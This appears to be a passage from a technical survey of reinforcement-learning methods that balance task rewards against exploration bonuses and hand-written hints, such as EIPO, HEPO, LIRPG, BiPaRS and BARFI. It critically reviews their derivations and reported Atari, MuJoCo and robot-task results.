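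### Two policies that share their experience

EIPO needs the task returns of both the mixed policy $\pi$ and the task-only policy $\pi_E$. Running both for every update would require collecting twice as much data, so each stage of training runs one policy and updates the other. The agent follows $\pi_E$ and updates $\pi$ in the max-stage, and does the reverse in the min-stage.

The max-stage objective comes from a telescoping sum. Let $V_E$ be the value function of $\pi_E$ for the task reward. Then $-\alpha J_E(\pi_E)$ is the expected value of $-\alpha V_E(s_0)$, and spreading it over the steps of an episode gives

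$$J_{E+I}(\pi) + \alpha J_E(\pi) - \alpha J_E(\pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r^E_t + \lambda r^I_t + \alpha\big[r^E_t + \gamma V_E(s_{t+1}) - V_E(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward whose potential is the value function of the task-only policy $\pi_E$. It is positive when a step turned out better for the task than $\pi_E$ would have done on average.

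The expectation is over the states that $\pi$ visits, while the data come from $\pi_E$. Chen and colleagues correct for the difference in actions by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, and they clip this ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1, as PPO does. They don't correct for the difference in states. Their derivation assumes that the two policies are identical at the start of each max-stage, but no step in the algorithm makes them identical. As a further approximation, they leave $\alpha$ out of the mixed policy's value function in the min-stage, because a network had trouble fitting a target that changed with $\alpha$.

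The max-stage continues as long as the left-hand side of the equation above keeps rising, and the min-stage as long as it keeps falling. Switching between stages at every iteration gave worse results, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn. The multiplier starts at 0.5 and changes only at the end of a max-stage, with a step size of 0.005.

In practice, then, the agent only has to match a task-only policy $\pi_E$ that is itself still learning, not the best possible policy. The constraint has no effect until $\pi_E$ has found some task reward. Suppose neither policy has reached the end of path A. Both have a task return of 0, so every policy satisfies the constraint and the multiplier $\alpha$ stays at 0.5. Even if the agent knew about path A, the path would be worth only $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ at this value of $\alpha$, less than room B. Once $\pi_E$ has learned path A,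 its task return is 0.9 higher than the agent's, and each update adds at most $0.005 \times 0.9 = 0.0045$ to $\alpha$. At that rate, $\alpha$ needs at least 161 updates to pass 1.22.

In *CIM*, Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022) deliberately leave the constraint empty until the agent earns some task reward, so that it is free to explore. The agent maximises a novelty objective throughout, but after its first reward it must also earn slightly more task reward than in the previous iteration. If the task return levels off, the agent keeps missing this requirement, so the multiplier keeps rising and the weight on novelty shrinks toward zero. The effect is much like a fade that begins only after the agent has found the reward. In tests on five control tasks with sparse rewards, the agents did worse without the multiplier. The method also had help from a person, who limited the novelty bonus to quantities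 relevant to the task, such as the robot's forward position and speed.

### A corridor of moving dots

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small grid world. The agent sees a 5-by-5 area around itself and gets a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot near the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains red dots that move to new random positions in every episode, so the RND bonus there never runs out.

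Over five runs, the plain RND agent was distracted by the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus. The EIPO agent did best, slightly ahead of the agent with no bonus, possibly because the no-bonus agent failed to find the goal in some runs.

The multiplier $\alpha$ fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring to exploiting. Under the update rule, $\alpha$ falls when the mixed policy's estimated task return is above the task-only policy's, as it should be if the bonus is helping. However, those estimates come from clipped data and an imperfect value function, and they could easily be wrong early in training.

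### EIPO on 61 Atari games

The larger test ran each method at least five times on each of 61 Atari games, with RND as the bonus and the same starting multiplier throughout. It included two simpler ways of limiting the bonus, a linear fade and a method from *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021).

Decoupling uses two policies. The first is trained on the mixed reward and is used only to collect data. The second is trained on that data with the task reward alone. The bonus can't change which behaviour is optimal for the second policy, because it never enters that policy's reward, but it does affect the data that policy learns from. If the first policy spends nearly all its time in room B, there will be little data on path A.

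Schäfer and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.01 to 100. In a small grid task where exploring leads to the goal, two of their three decoupled agents came close to the best return at almost every weight. In a hallway where the agent has to stop at a goal instead of exploring further, no agent learned much at very small or very large weights. Training also became unstable when the two policies drifted apart, and penalizing their divergence reduced the instability. Chen and colleagues' version includes such a penalty but no constraint on task return, so it helps show whether keeping the policies similar is enough.

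The main measure was the probability that a run of one method scores higher than a run of another on the same game, averaged over the games. EIPO's probability of beating task-only training was 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67), and plain RND's was 0.49 (0.46 to 0.52). EIPO's probability of beating the linear fade was 0.59. The decoupled agents did no better against task-only training than RND with a rescaled task reward.

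That rescaling matters for reading the results. Chen and colleagues found that dividing the task reward by a running measure of its spread improved RND, so they used it for EIPO, the fade and the decoupled agents as well. These are the mean scores on six of the games:

| Game | Task reward only | Plain RND | RND, rescaled task reward | Linear fade | Decoupled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
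| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 0 | 2,485 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 42,300 | 50,798 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 9,965 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 138,957 | 137,036 |

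In *James Bond*, rescaling alone raises RND's score from 3,972 to 13,474, so the constraint accounts for only the remaining part of EIPO's improvement. The paper uses this game as one of its main examples of RND hurting performance and EIPO restoring it. In *Star Gunner*, rescaling hardly helps RND, and EIPO scores three times as much as either version.

Chen and colleagues say that EIPO matched or beat task-only training in every game, but its mean score was about 9% lower in *Crazy Climber* and 11% lower in *Gopher*. With around five runs per game, these differences may be noise. But the constraint does not guarantee that EIPO will match task-only training. Training enforces the constraint only approximately, and $\pi_E$ learns partly from the mixed policy's data, so $\pi_E$ is not the policy that task-only training would produce.

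EIPO's advantage could also have come from the many easy games, with worse results on the hard ones. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at the 30 games in which RND beat task-only training, and divided each score by the task-only score after subtracting the score of random play. EIPO averaged 436 (interval 109 to 875) and plain RND 385 (86 to 757), so the intervals overlap almost completely.

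One game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, accounts for most of these averages. Task-only training scored about 0.2 in it, so dividing by that score turns EIPO's 2,485 points into roughly 12,400. Averaged over 30 games, this contributes around 414 of EIPO's 436, and the same calculation gives 380 of RND's 385. The medians, which are more informative about the other games, were 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for plain RND, again with overlapping intervals. EIPO seems to keep most of the benefit on games where the bonus helps, but there is no sign that it increases that benefit.

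Chen and colleagues tried five values of the weight $\lambda$ on each of six games. No value worked well across the games, and they report that EIPO beat RND even when $\lambda$ was tuned separately for each game. EIPO's multiplier rose over time in most games, as in a fade. In *Carnival*, however, it fell near the end of training while the score jumped, so a fixed fade would have moved the weight in the wrong direction.

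The results were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), a bonus for errors in predicting the consequences of actions, and kept the same multiplier settings. EIPO matched ICM in games where that bonus helped and narrowed the gap in some where it hurt, such as *Kaboom!*. In that game, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, and the agent gets a large bonus for seeing them. EIPO did poorly in *Enduro*, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it cannot turn the bonus off completely. A finite multiplier can only shrink the bonus relative to the task reward, and EIPO's small steps limit how much the bonus shrinks within one training run.

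### Taking the hint policy as the reference

A task-only policy is a weak reference if it learns almost nothing, as often happens in robotics. Engineers usually write a dense reward by hand there, with terms for things like keeping the gripper close to the handle, and train on that hint. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore require the agent to do at least as well as a policy $\pi_H$ trained on the hint alone. If $H(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of hints, HEPO solves

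$$\max_\pi\ J_E(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) \ge J_E(\pi_H)$$

The derivation goes as before. The agent trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r^E + h$, where $h$ is the hint at each step, and the gap $J_E(\pi) - J_E(\pi_H)$ determines whether the multiplier $\alpha$ falls or rises. The implementation is simpler than EIPO's because it has no stages. Each policy collects half of the data in every iteration, and both learn from all of it. The multiplier starts at 0. Its raw gradient tended to explode, so Lee and colleagues take the median of the last eight estimates and pass it to Adam, a standard minimisation algorithm. The earlier warning about ordinary minimisation techniques and overshoot may apply here.

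On the example with $c = 0.2$, HEPO permits room B. The hint policy goes straight there for the hints and has a task return of 0, so every policy satisfies the constraint. A fully trained agent therefore keeps a multiplier of 0 and chooses the 2 from room B over the 0.9 from path A, even if it has learned path A perfectly. EIPO would move this agent back to path A once its task-only policy had learned the way.

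In fact, HEPO's constraint never rules out the best policy for the plain mixed objective. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximises $J_E + H$. Then

$$J_E(\pi^*) + H(\pi^*) \ge J_E(\pi_H) + H(\pi_H) \quad \text{and} \quad H(\pi_H) \ge H(\pi^*)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $J_E(\pi^*) \ge J_E(\pi_H)$. A perfectly trained agent would therefore meet the constraint without any multiplier, and HEPO has the same solutions as maximizing the sum of the two rewards. As with EIPO, the constraint can help only while the policies are imperfect, for instance by putting more weight on the task reward while the mixed policy is behind the hint policy.

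Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses, depends on the same choice of reference. An agent that sits in room B forever has hacked its reward if the reference policy takes path A, but not if the reference is the hint policy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy for the task.

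### Robot tasks and student-written hints

The evidence for HEPO is therefore experimental. Lee and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, including walking, flying and handling objects with two robotic hands. The benchmarks came with carefully engineered hints. The task reward was the robot's progress or tracking accuracy in the movement tasks, and 1 for success and 0 otherwise in the manipulation tasks. With five runs per task, HEPO had a 62% probability of beating a policy trained on the hint alone, and the confidence interval lay entirely above 50%.

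None of the other methods improved on the hint alone. A fixed sum of task reward and hint, with one weight chosen on three of the tasks and used for all 29, did slightly worse than the hint alone. EIPO beat task-only training but not the hint, as one would expect if its task-only policy was too weak to be a useful reference.

On three tasks, replacing HEPO's reference with a task-only policy lowered its performance, sometimes below that of the hint alone. Since the constraint has no effect on the ideal solution, part of HEPO's advantage may come from its data. The hint policy collects half of that data, and it usually gets further in these tasks than a task-only policy would. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of HEPO in which the policies took turns collecting data, as in EIPO. This version fell behind midway through training, and they suspect that the data from one policy had drifted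 too far from what the other would do.

They also ran HEPO on *Montezuma's Revenge* with RND as the hint. It scored higher than EIPO, and after 400 million frames it did about as well as earlier RND agents had after two billion. RND agents explore this game well even without the task reward, so the hint policy is a good source of data here too.

Lee and colleagues tested hints written by people who are not experts in reward design. Twelve graduate students each wrote a hint for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, with limited time to write code, train an agent, watch videos of it and revise. To avoid favouring either algorithm, the researchers had one group of students develop their hints with HEPO and the other with PPO. They then trained both algorithms on all twelve final hints. They scaled the scores so that PPO with the benchmark's original hint scores 1, and averaged the middle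 half of the runs.

| Training method | Normalised task return (95% interval) | Probability of beating the hint alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hint alone, with PPO | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.52) | – |
| HEPO | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.03) | 0.73 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| HuRL, which reduces the hint on a schedule | 0.00 | 0.33 |

HEPO did significantly better than the hint alone for nine of the twelve hints. Some of the hints were badly flawed. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

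This is good evidence that HEPO can cope with a poor hint, but weaker evidence that the constraint is the reason. HEPO's agent trains on the task reward as well as the hint, while the PPO agent trains only on the hint. The study has no agent trained on a plain sum of the two, so part of the increase from 0.44 to 0.94 may come from adding the task reward rather than from the constraint. The study also covers only one robot task. HEPO still depends on the hint, since its average score for each hint had a correlation of 0.9 with the score from training on that hint alone.

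### Does policy invariance fail in practice?

On the 29 robot tasks, potential-based shaping did no better than task-only training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of policy invariance "rarely holds in practice", but their experiments don't support such a strong claim.

The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning, so a low score doesn't show that the optimum has moved. An agent that struggles with a sparse task reward will keep struggling if the potential is unhelpful, as some of Forbes and colleagues' DoorKey agents did.

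The potential was also a poor choice. Lee and colleagues used the hint itself, so that the agent received

$$r^E_t + \gamma h_{t+1} - h_t$$

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which measures the total task reward still to come. A hint is a reward for a single step, and its size may have little to do with that total. Suppose a hint gives a reward of 1 on every step that the gripper is near the handle. Used directly, it rewards the agent for staying there. If it is instead used as a potential with a discount of 0.99, the agent gains about 1 on arrival and then loses 0.01 on each further step near the handle, so most of the intended encouragement is gone.

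Many of these hints also aren't functions of the state alone, so the original theorem doesn't cover them as potentials. The hint for a walking robot, for example, subtracts a penalty for large motor commands. The formula can even turn this penalty into a reward. If a forceful action lowers $h_t$ by 0.1, it raises $-h_t$ by 0.1. The previous step's reward falls by almost the same amount through $\gamma h_t$, but standard training credits an action only with the rewards that come after it. So the agent learns that the forceful action earns 0.1 more reward. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's correction for potentials that depend on actions is meant to prevent this kind of error, but the formula above doesn't include it.

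Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues make the narrower point that policy invariance doesn't imply policy improvement. Their results do support that, at least for shaping with these hints. To test invariance itself, someone would need a task small enough to compute the optimal policies with and without the shaping reward, and a potential that meets the theorem's conditions.

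## Learning the auxiliary reward by its effect on task return

EIPO and HEPO leave the auxiliary reward fixed and adjust a single weight on the task reward. Adjusting that weight can't remove the harmful parts of the auxiliary reward while keeping the helpful ones. Another approach is to change the auxiliary reward itself during training, state by state, and keep the changes that raise the task return of an agent that learns from it.

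### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this test into a definition. It needs a particular learning agent, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that the agent could learn from, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function $F$ that scores everything the agent does in its lifetime. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected score:

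$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

Here $h_r$ is the full history of an agent that learns from $r$ in a randomly drawn environment. The paper is about evolution, so fitness $F$ represents reproductive success and the reward represents whatever an animal is born to enjoy. For an engineer, $F$ is the task return. Because $F$ includes the effect of mistakes the agent makes while learning, a reward that produces a good policy early scores higher than one that produces the same policy late.

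In the paper's first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step it isn't hungry, and it gets hungry again one step after eating. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on Q-learning agents. Each reward gave a fixed value to each combination of hunger and thirst.

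The best reward gave the agent -0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and -0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 per step for thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

A second experiment hid food in boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could raise fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening boxes attractive even then. Agents with this reward were already skilled at opening boxes when the food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn to use them.

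### Why a limited learner can need a different reward

An agent that always found the best policy for its reward would not need an auxiliary reward, because the task reward alone would lead it to the highest task return. An auxiliary reward can therefore help only by compensating for the agent's limits. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by limiting agents in several ways and searching for the best reward for each.

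In one test, a bird hunts worms at the ends of three corridors and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, every direction looks equally good and the bird wanders at random. A bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it search systematically. The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. For birds that planned between these two depths, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

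The other worm-hunting tests let the agent plan without limit but gave it a faulty picture of its surroundings. The table gives worms eaten per step. For the first row, the last column shows the result for an agent without that row's limitation. For the other two rows, it shows the result of taking the best route around the obstacle.

| Limit on the agent | Random actions | Task reward | Best reward found | Reference |
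|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the worm only on reaching it | 0.0060 | 0.000009 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Can't tell two cells of a dark room apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Ignores how the worm's position affects the wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the dark room, the agent with the task reward kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model of the room predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward had a weight of 0.267 on eating and -0.963 on the recent error of the agent's model. With this reward, the agent learned to avoid places where its model predicted badly, and took the longer way around.

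That reward depends mostly on something other than worms, and an agent with a correct model would gain nothing from pursuing it. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit disappears for unlimited agents. They also point out that the food keeps moving in these tasks, so a limited agent does best if it never stops exploring. PIES would fade out the recency bonus and PBIM would cancel it, so either method would remove what was helping the agent. Policy invariance preserves the behaviour of an ideal agent, which may not be what a limited agent needs.

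### Which variables sit at each level

With $\eta$ for the parameters of the auxiliary reward and $\theta$ for those of the policy, the problem becomes

$$\max_\eta\ J_E\big(\theta^*(\eta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\eta) = \arg\max_\theta\ J_{E+I}(\theta;\eta)$$

The outer variables $\eta$ may be entries in a small table, the weights of a neural network, or the weights on a hint. The inner variables are always the policy's parameters. The policy is never trained directly on the outer score, and the auxiliary reward affects that score only through the policy it produces.

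This problem has a trivial solution if the inner optimisation always succeeds, because an auxiliary reward of zero already gives the highest possible $J_E$. Practical methods therefore replace the exact maximum with the policy that a real learner reaches, and search for auxiliary rewards that help that learner.

The exact version also provides no useful gradient. In the choice between path A and room B, the outer score is flat on both sides of its jump at $c = 0.09$, so its slope at $c = 0.2$ is zero even though a smaller bonus would be better. A partly trained policy responds more gradually to changes in the bonus, which makes learning by gradient possible.

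### LIRPG and the chain rule through one update

The early experiments tried thousands of rewards one by one, which is impractical for a reward with thousands of parameters. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) replaced this search with a gradient computed through one policy update. Its method, LIRPG, trains a policy network alongside a second network that computes an auxiliary reward $r_\eta(s,a)$ at every step.

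Each round starts with an ordinary policy update on the mixed objective, where $\alpha$ is now the policy's step size:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{E+I}(\theta;\eta)$$

The new parameters $\theta'$ depend on $\eta$, because the auxiliary reward helped determine the direction of the update. The chain rule then gives the effect of $\eta$ on the task return of the new policy:

$$\nabla_\eta J_E(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J_E(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

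The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient for the task reward. For an action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$, the second is

$$\nabla_\eta\theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second factor doesn't include the task reward, because the task reward doesn't depend on $\eta$. The network raises its auxiliary reward for a step if a larger one would have made an action more likely and that action leads to more task reward. The first factor strictly requires fresh data from the new policy, but LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the change in action probabilities.

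The two-way choice shows what this does. Suppose the agent takes path A with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, starting at $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, with a step size of 1 for the policy and 0.1 for the bonus. At first the bonus pulls the agent toward room B, but each round also lowers $c$:

| Rounds completed | Bonus $c$ | Probability of path A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.43 |
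| 2 | 0.092 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| 4 | -0.013 | 0.43 |

After the third round, the bonus is below 0.09 and the agent starts to return to path A. After the fourth, the bonus has become a penalty. A bonus of zero would already be safe, but a penalty on room B makes the agent learn path A faster, so the gradient keeps lowering $c$.

The correction depends on the agent still trying both options. The gradient with respect to $c$ is roughly $-9\,[q(1-q)]^2$, which is about 640 times smaller at $q = 0.01$ than at $q = 0.5$. Once the agent almost always chooses room B, its data therefore contain very little information about what is wrong with the bonus. If the agent has never reached the end of path A, every task return in its data is zero, and so is the estimated gradient. LIRPG can improve how an agent learns from a task reward it sometimes finds, but it has no mechanism for finding that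 reward the first time, which is the purpose of RND.

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. They chose games in which the underlying algorithm, A2C, already performed well but had room to improve, so none of them required a bonus to find any reward. LIRPG scored higher than A2C in all 15 games, and by more than ten percent in nine. However, the researchers tried 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while A2C used only its default settings. Picking the best of 24 noisy averages favours LIRPG even if the learned reward has no effect, so the smaller improvements may not be real.

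The second set of tests used a single setting for all five tasks, each with a different simulated robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots received their task reward in a lump every 20 steps. Over ten runs per task, LIRPG improved on PPO for four of the robots and did worse on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. Zheng and colleagues also trained policies on the learned reward alone. Compared with policies trained on the mixture of learned and task rewards, these did about as well in three tasks, worse in one and better in one. The learned reward therefore evidently contained much of the information in the task reward.

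### Matching the directions of two gradients

For a small step size, we can read off what LIRPG is maximising. Write $J_I$ for the expected discounted sum of auxiliary rewards. To first order, the task return after one update is

$$J_E(\theta') \approx J_E(\theta) + \alpha\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J_E\rVert^2 + \alpha\lambda\,\nabla_\theta J_E \cdot \nabla_\theta J_I$$

Only the last term depends on $\eta$. LIRPG increases the dot product of the two gradients, which turns the auxiliary reward's policy gradient toward that of the task reward. In the example, these gradients point in opposite directions for any positive $c$, so $c$ falls.

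Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, use this matching directly. They call the policy gradient of a reward its "motivation" and try to reduce the angle between the two motivations, which they approximate by maximising

$$\nabla_\theta J_E \cdot \nabla_\theta J_I - \beta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J_I\rVert$$

The second term prevents the learned reward from improving its score just by getting larger. The reward is a weighted sum of events that the designer lists, such as eating an apple or picking up a weapon, so there are only a few weights to learn.

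A theorem in the paper states that this objective solves the outer problem. The proof covers only one policy update, so it supports a claim about the direction of the policy gradient at the current policy. Two rewards can have nearly the same gradient at that policy and still have different optimal policies, for instance if they differ only in rooms that the agent rarely enters.

The method outperformed PPO, a count bonus, potential-based shaping and LIRPG in three small grid worlds and two MuJoCo tasks, but the designer's list of events contributed to these results. In Hopper, a one-legged robot received its task reward only at the end of each run. At every step, however, the learned reward took as input which of 11 ranges the original, immediate reward fell into, so the method only had to learn that the higher ranges were better. In a version of the hungry-thirsty task, Wang and colleagues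 attribute the agent's drinking to a term that kept the weights close to their starting values. The result may therefore depend on the starting weights.

### A policy that takes the reward as an input

Looking one update ahead ignores the reward's earlier effects on the policy. *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) places LIRPG within the larger problem by comparing it to hyperparameter tuning, where someone adjusts the settings of a training run to improve the result on held-out data. The learned reward corresponds to the training loss, and the task return to the held-out result.

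The full derivative of the task return with respect to the auxiliary reward's parameters $\eta$ has four parts. LIRPG keeps the part that comes from the returns used in the latest policy update. It drops the part that comes from earlier rewards' effect on the policy that the update starts from. The other two parts are zero in LIRPG because they arise only if the policy takes $\eta$ as an input.

Zhang and colleagues give the policy the auxiliary reward's parameters as an input. The last layer of their policy network scales and shifts its signals by amounts computed from the last layer of the reward network. During training, they add random noise to the reward's parameters so that the policy learns how to behave under a range of slightly different rewards. The gradient of task return with respect to the reward's parameters can then be computed through this connection, without differentiating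 through a policy update.

The shortcut is accurate only if the connection is flexible enough to express how the best policy changes with the reward. Its accuracy also depends on the size of the noise. In the two-way choice, suppose $c$ is 0.2 and the noise moves it by only about 0.01. A fully trained policy would choose room B at every value of $c$ that came up in training, so its response to $c$ would be zero. Unless the noise sometimes took $c$ below 0.09, the policy could not learn that path A becomes better there.

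A further term keeps the total learned reward over a stretch of behaviour close to the total task reward. If the totals matched exactly over whole episodes, for every policy and without discounting, the two rewards would rank all policies identically and differ only in their timing. Training enforces the match only approximately, and only on behaviour the agent has already shown, so it does not guarantee that the two rewards rank policies the same way.

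On every MuJoCo task Zhang and colleagues tested, with five runs each, the new method reached a higher final return than PPO or LIRPG. In several tasks it was behind for the first half of training. They also tried potential-based shaping and found no measurable effect on final performance.

### Learning how much of a hint to use

LIRPG and its successor start from nothing, so their experiments don't show what happens to a designer's bad hint. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a hint $f$ and learn a weight $z_\eta$ for every state and action:

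$$\tilde r(s,a) = r^E(s,a) + z_\eta(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

BiPaRS multiplies the hint by a learned weight $z_\eta$, whose parameters are the outer variables. If the hint in room B is 0.2 per step, a weight of 1 makes the room worth 2, and any weight below 0.45 leaves path A as the better choice. A weight of zero removes the hint and a negative weight reverses it, so BiPaRS can repair a hint with the wrong sign, like the distance terms that two of the students wrote for the cabinet task. But it can't supply a reward where the hint is zero, because any weight times zero is zero.

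Hu and colleagues show that the outer gradient has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, except that it needs the derivative of the policy with respect to $\eta$ instead of $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\eta J_E = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta \log\pi_\theta(s,a)\;Q_E(s,a)\big]$$

Nobody can compute that derivative directly, so they propose three approximations:

- Explicit mapping gives the policy the weights $z_\eta(s)$ as an extra input and differentiates through it, a similar idea to that of Zhang and colleagues.
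- Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also carries the derivative forward from one round to the next, so that older effects of the weights still count.

The third approximation is the most complete, but it has to keep a matrix with one entry for every pair of a policy parameter and a weight parameter. For two small networks with 10,000 parameters each, the matrix would have 100 million entries.

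In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Hu and colleagues first tested their methods on balancing a pole on a cart, where the task reward is -1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The helpful auxiliary reward was 0.1 for each push in the direction the pole was leaning. Further tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo, and a last group used harmful auxiliary rewards. Hu and colleagues report that the methods made use of good auxiliary rewards, learned good policies despite harmful ones, and in some tests turned a harmful one into a useful one. A NeurIPS review of the paper also describes cart-and-pole tests with random auxiliary rewards, and tests in which a new agent trained from scratch with the learned weights.

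The cart-pole task is a favourable setting for testing harmful hints because the agent receives a reward of -1 each time the pole falls. The task return therefore shows from the first episodes whether a change to the weights has helped. It would not show this if a bad hint kept the agent away from a reward it had never seen.

### BARFI: blending, and shortening the horizon

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine a hint with a reward learned from scratch. They argue for going beyond potential-based rewards because, in policy-gradient training, these do not change the expected update if the potential is constant at the end of an episode. The rewards that follow an action then telescope to a number that depends only on the state in which the agent took it, so they change only the noise in the update, and may increase it. Similarly,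 Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping in Q-learning amounts to starting with a different table of Q-values.

Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on a blend of three terms:

$$r_\eta(s,a) = \eta_1(s,a) + \eta_2(s)\,r^E(s,a) + \eta_3(s)\,f(s,a)$$

The first term can add a reward anywhere, the second rescales the task reward and the third rescales the hint. The inner learner also uses a learned discount $\tilde\gamma$ in place of the task's own. The outer problem is to choose $\eta$ and $\tilde\gamma$ to maximise

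$$J_E\big(\theta(\eta,\tilde\gamma)\big) - \kappa\,\tilde\gamma$$

where $\theta(\eta,\tilde\gamma)$ is the policy at which the inner learner settles and $\kappa$ sets the strength of a penalty on large discounts. The task return $J_E$ still uses the original discount. Unlike LIRPG, BARFI computes the outer gradient at the point where the inner training has converged, by implicit differentiation.

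Penalising the discount favours rewards that promptly reflect whether an action was good, because a small discount can only work with such rewards. With a discount of 0, the agent considers only the next reward. If it has only the task reward, it can't distinguish path A from room B, since both give zero reward on the first step. If the learned term adds 0.9 for entering path A, the agent makes the right choice immediately.

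Because $\tilde\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, the penalty can also leave the best solution of the penalised problem up to $\kappa$ below the best achievable task return. This bound assumes that the outer optimisation finds the true optimum, which gradient steps on neural networks don't ensure.

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with a plain sum of task reward and hint, and with potential-based shaping that uses the hint as the potential. The helpful hints rewarded actions that matched a known good policy. The misleading hint for the cart and pole rewarded actions that matched a bad policy, and the weaker hint for Mountain Car rewarded high speed, which is only partly related to reaching the goal. The best possible scores are 500 for the cart and pole and about 1 for Mountain Car.

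| Method | Cart and pole, helpful hint | Cart and pole, misleading hint | Mountain Car, helpful hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI outperformed the plain sum when the hint was bad, but not when it was helpful. For someone who can't tell in advance which kind of hint they have, that advantage is worth giving up a few points. However, the table has no agent trained on the task reward alone, so it doesn't show whether BARFI gained anything from the speed hint or only learned to ignore it.

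Potential-based shaping gave strange results because of a problem that also arose in the robot experiments with HEPO. The hint depends on the action, so the shaping formula trains the agent to avoid the recommended actions. The agent therefore succeeds only when the hints are bad.

In a small grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a misleading auxiliary reward of 50 for entering the centre square, BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. A third test used HalfCheetah, a running robot with a task reward for moving forward and an auxiliary reward that slightly penalises effort. All the methods learned with the penalty at its usual strength. When Gupta and colleagues made it four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that uses more memory made progress across 15 runs.

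BARFI collects its first episodes using the plain sum of the task and auxiliary rewards, before it adjusts anything. A sufficiently bad auxiliary reward could therefore still do harm at the start if it kept the agent from seeing any task reward during those episodes.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

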